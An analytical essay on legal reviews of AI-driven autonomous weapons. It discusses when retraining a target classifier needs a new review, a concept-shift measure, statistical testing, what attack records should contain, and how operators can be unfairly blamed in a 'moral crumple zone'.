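In the Lieber Institute article *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough describe a scenario from a symposium in May 2025. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and the sensors of autonomous weapons stop recognising the tanks. Engineers respond by retraining the software, and forces in the field might need the update within hours. McKee and Colclough ask at what point such retraining requires a new legal review but do not propose an answer.

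Under the Army's rule, the update needs a new review if it substantially changes the weapon's intended use or anticipated effects. The weapon is still meant to strike tanks, but its effects may have changed. If the new training images include many tanks with tyres and few civilian vehicles carrying them, the model may learn to treat tyres as a sign of a tank. It would do well in a test on disguised tanks but might attack a lorry full of scrap tyres.

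Comparing the model's reasons before and after the update could reveal this. In the invented example below, engineers use the same pictures of tanks both times and record each concept's average contribution to the evidence for "tank".

| Concept | Share before the update | Share after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Turret | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Gun barrel | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Tyres | 0.00 | 0.25 |
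| Everything else | 0.10 | 0.10 |

One simple measure of the overall change is

D = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of concept i before and after. D is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the model now relies on entirely different concepts. Here it is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.25) = 0.25, so a quarter of the evidence has moved to other concepts. An armed force could require lawyers to examine any update above a certain value of D. The number cannot tell them whether the change is dangerous, but the row for tyres tells engineers what to test next.

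This check has serious gaps. If the list of concepts had not included "tyres", the check would have counted the new evidence under "everything else" or not measured it. The comparison also has to use the same example pictures for each concept, because Ramaswamy and colleagues found that different collections can produce very different explanations of the same network. Some updates also change a weapon's effects without changing the reasons behind the model's scores. If an engineer lowers the score needed for an attack from 0.8 to 0.5, D stays at 0, but the weapon will strike objects that it previously ignored. A low D therefore should not exempt an update from review.

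Lawyers disagree about how often weapons should be reviewed. Copeland, in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach*, describes three stages: informing designers of the law, deciding whether the weapon is lawful, and monitoring whether it stays lawful during use. Buchan thinks Article 36 requires a new review only after a material change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count, but it would count if a state modified software that defends its own networks to attack an enemy's. Retraining falls between these examples, because the purpose stays the same but the behaviour may change in ways nobody intended.

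Delegates in Geneva had the same difficulty in September 2026. The draft called for reviews of modifications with "substantial" effects, and Mexico, Belgium and others had concerns about the word. The United Kingdom preferred "material impact" on a weapon's targeting functions or anticipated effects, because reviewers know that standard better. This wording appears to demand less than Britain's 2016 promise to review any change in use or capability, though the two might have the same effect in practice. Delegations did not settle how to measure a material impact on a neural network.

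McKee and Colclough suggest letting lawyers in the theatre of operations review modifications to a system that headquarters has already approved, and using AI to help decide which cases are urgent. A comparison of concepts could help identify the urgent cases, and would give a local lawyer, who may have no engineering training, something more useful to discuss with the engineers than a new accuracy figure.

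### Obstacles to using explanations in a review

Reviewers have no accepted pass mark. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, say that limited state practice and a lack of standard methods reduce the value of reviews. The law does not set a maximum error rate for a classifier or a minimum score for the faithfulness of its explanations. Reviewers can still use statistics to work out how much testing a claim requires. If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. To support a claim that it mistakes fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for targets, the system would have to classify about 3,000 such vehicles correctly in a row, in conditions like those of its expected use. In principle, this testing must start again after every retraining, which is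 hard to reconcile with updates every few hours.

A completeness score of 80% has no comparable legal meaning, since the missing 20% might be harmless details or something that matters, such as a dirt track. Reviewers could still set a modest requirement of their own. They could, for example, ask the supplier to show that removing the named concepts changes the label much more often than removing random ones, and to report every vehicle type for which it does not.

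Secrecy makes it hard for states to learn from one another. The Pentagon classifies its review records because they contain military and proprietary information, though its lawyers often share them with colleagues in other services. Dutch officials can see reviews only if they need to. Sweden is more open, since anyone can request documents that aren't classified. Buchan notes that secrecy has made people doubt whether some states review weapons rigorously, or at all. It also means one state might discover that a widely sold model relies on dirt tracks while other buyers don't know.

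Suppliers may also refuse to give access to their models' internals. A buyer cannot rely on the manufacturer's view that a weapon is lawful, or on another state's review, and Buchan quotes a warning that sellers "may well make impressive assertions" about accuracy and legality. Concept activation vectors, CRAFT and VisionLogic all require access to the network's internal activations. If the supplier provides only a program that returns boxes, labels and scores, the reviewer can still blur parts of an image and run the program again, but cannot check which internal features responded or verify the supplier's own explanation. Governments have the most leverage before they sign a contract, when they can demand access to the model, its training data and every later version.

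Finally, most explanations describe one image, while a reviewer has to judge the weapon in its expected use. A thousand sensible explanations of lorries on dry roads reveal little about how the model handles lorries in snow. The reviewer needs to look for patterns in explanations from a representative range of scenes, including those in which the model failed. UNIDIR's *Field manual multi-domain scenario catalogue* (2026) could help reviewers choose scenes, since it sets out realistic uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air, each with questions about IHL. But a scenario written by lawyers may not vary the things that mislead a classifier, such as the height of the grass, so engineers would have to add those.

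### What a record of an attack should contain

Reviewers approve a weapon based on a prediction about how it will behave. If an attack goes wrong, investigators need to know whether the prediction was mistaken, whether somebody ignored a condition of the weapon's approval, or whether the person approving the attack made an error that better software would not have prevented. The proposal in Geneva to keep operational logs did not specify their contents. The table lists suggested minimum contents for the logs of a system that shows concept explanations to an operator.

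| Item | What it could prove | What it could not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Original sensor images, with times and settings | What was visible, and what the model received | What was indoors or outside the frame |
| Exact model version, threshold and image-processing software | Whether reviewers had approved this version; it also lets engineers run it again | Whether the approval was sound |
| All boxes, labels and scores, including those below the threshold | Whether the software detected a person and did not display the detection | Whether nobody was there, if it detected nothing |
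| Concepts, strengths and regions, with the version of the explanation method | What reasons the system gave | Whether those were the real reasons |
| A copy of the operator's screen | Whether the explanation was visible or hidden behind another window | Whether she read or understood it |
| Her actions, with times, including any classification she made first | How long she had, and whether she changed her mind | What she was thinking |
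| Orders, conditions from the review, and other intelligence she received | Who chose the area and pace, and whether warnings reached her | Whether she could have refused in practice |

The recorded times need to be precise. Suppose the label and explanation appeared at 14:03:12 and the officer approved the strike at 14:03:15. If a person needs four seconds to check one concept, the officer could not have checked any of the five on her screen. If the two times came from computers whose clocks differed by two seconds, this conclusion would be uncertain, so the system has to synchronise the clocks.

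Storage limits do not justify leaving material out of the record. An uncompressed colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes up about 6.2 megabytes, so one image for each of 10,000 possible targets would need only 62 gigabytes. Video needs more space, but an armed force can keep the minutes around each decision. Tampering is a bigger worry. To detect it, software can calculate a digital fingerprint for each file as it arrives and send the fingerprint to an office outside the unit. If someone later changes the file, its fingerprint will no longer match the one that office holds.

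An autonomous weapon may select a target when nobody is watching a screen. The record of the human decision then has to come from the moment of activation, and should include what the commander knew about the area, the weapon's limits and the kinds of object it might strike. The weapon's own data may be destroyed with it, or never arrive if the enemy jams its radio. Designers therefore need to decide in advance what the weapon will transmit before impact, and investigators may have only a single compressed image to work from.

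Recording only attacks would also be misleading. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes target selection in military doctrine as a multi-stage process that gradually narrows a pool of candidates. A log that begins with the final candidate cannot show why the software dropped the others. Keeping records of the targets that operators rejected, together with later evidence of what they were, would help engineers estimate how often people catch the model's mistakes. These records could also show whether operators reject fewer targets when the pace increases.

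### Keeping the explanation that the officer saw

Storing the original explanation is useful because engineers who calculate it again from the image and the model can get a different answer. Methods such as CRAFT and concept activation vectors involve random choices, and a newer version of the explanation software or a compressed copy of the image can also alter the result. Saving the random numbers and settings makes an exact repetition more likely, though small differences between computer chips may still affect the result when two concepts have almost the same importance.

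Even a perfect rerun of the explanation method would not establish what appeared on an officer's screen that day, which can decide whether she was at fault. Suppose her screen listed "launch tube", and a better method later finds that the model had relied on the gravel under the vehicle. If only the new explanation survives, she will appear to have approved an attack despite an obviously irrelevant reason. Conversely, if her screen listed "gravel" and a later calculation lists "launch tube", the later explanation alone could make a careless approval look reasonable.

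Investigators therefore need both explanations. The original shows what the officer could have known, and new tests on the preserved model may show why it made the mistake. A large difference between the two is also evidence about the people who approved the display, since they gave officers an explanation that did not describe the model.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for situations where an automated system fails and the nearest human operator is blamed, despite having had little control over the failure. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots with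 little practice in flying by hand at high altitude lost control of the aircraft.

A concept explanation could easily make this worse, as in the earlier case of the officer with three seconds to approve a strike. Suppose the strike killed a farmer, and the log shows that her screen listed "canvas cover" and "off-road tyres" but no camouflage. If the log covers only her screen and her click, it makes her easy to blame. Requiring officers to tick a box confirming they have read the explanation would make her even easier to blame, without giving officers any more time to read.

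A fuller record of the same strike might suggest that others were responsible. The legal review might have barred the model from districts with dirt tracks, but a planner sent the drone to one anyway and nobody told the operator about the restriction. Or her commander might have ordered a pace that left three seconds for each target. But if the record showed that she had two minutes to decide, knew about the restriction, had the authority to refuse and ignored a colleague who pointed out the farm, blaming her would be fair.

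Hindsight makes the explanation look clearer than it was. An investigator who knows that the lorry belonged to a farmer will notice the missing camouflage at once. Investigators can correct for this by showing the original screen to other trained officers under the same time limit, mixed in with ordinary cases, without telling them what happened. If most of them also approve the strike, the fault probably lies in the display, the training or the pace, and punishing one officer is unlikely to prevent the next mistake. This test is possible only if the record preserves the screen and the times.

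The Australian policy offers some protection against a moral crumple zone. It requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" at each stage of an AI system's life, who must document and communicate the system's risks and limitations before handing over to a successor. This would help investigators find where a warning was not passed on. The policy also promises that every outcome will be attributable to an identifiable official, but naming an official does not by itself close the responsibility gap. Stop Killer Robots argued similarly in Geneva in March 2026 that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control.

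Some of the people with the most influence over a classification may not work for the armed forces. An international lawyer reminded the expert group in September that individuals in private companies design, program and test these weapons, and said states should consider their potential responsibility too. An attack record can help with this only if it connects the model version to the company's records of who chose the training images, who tested the update and what they told the buyer. Without that connection, investigators may be able to reconstruct the officer's three seconds in detail but learn almost nothing about the months of work that determined what she saw.
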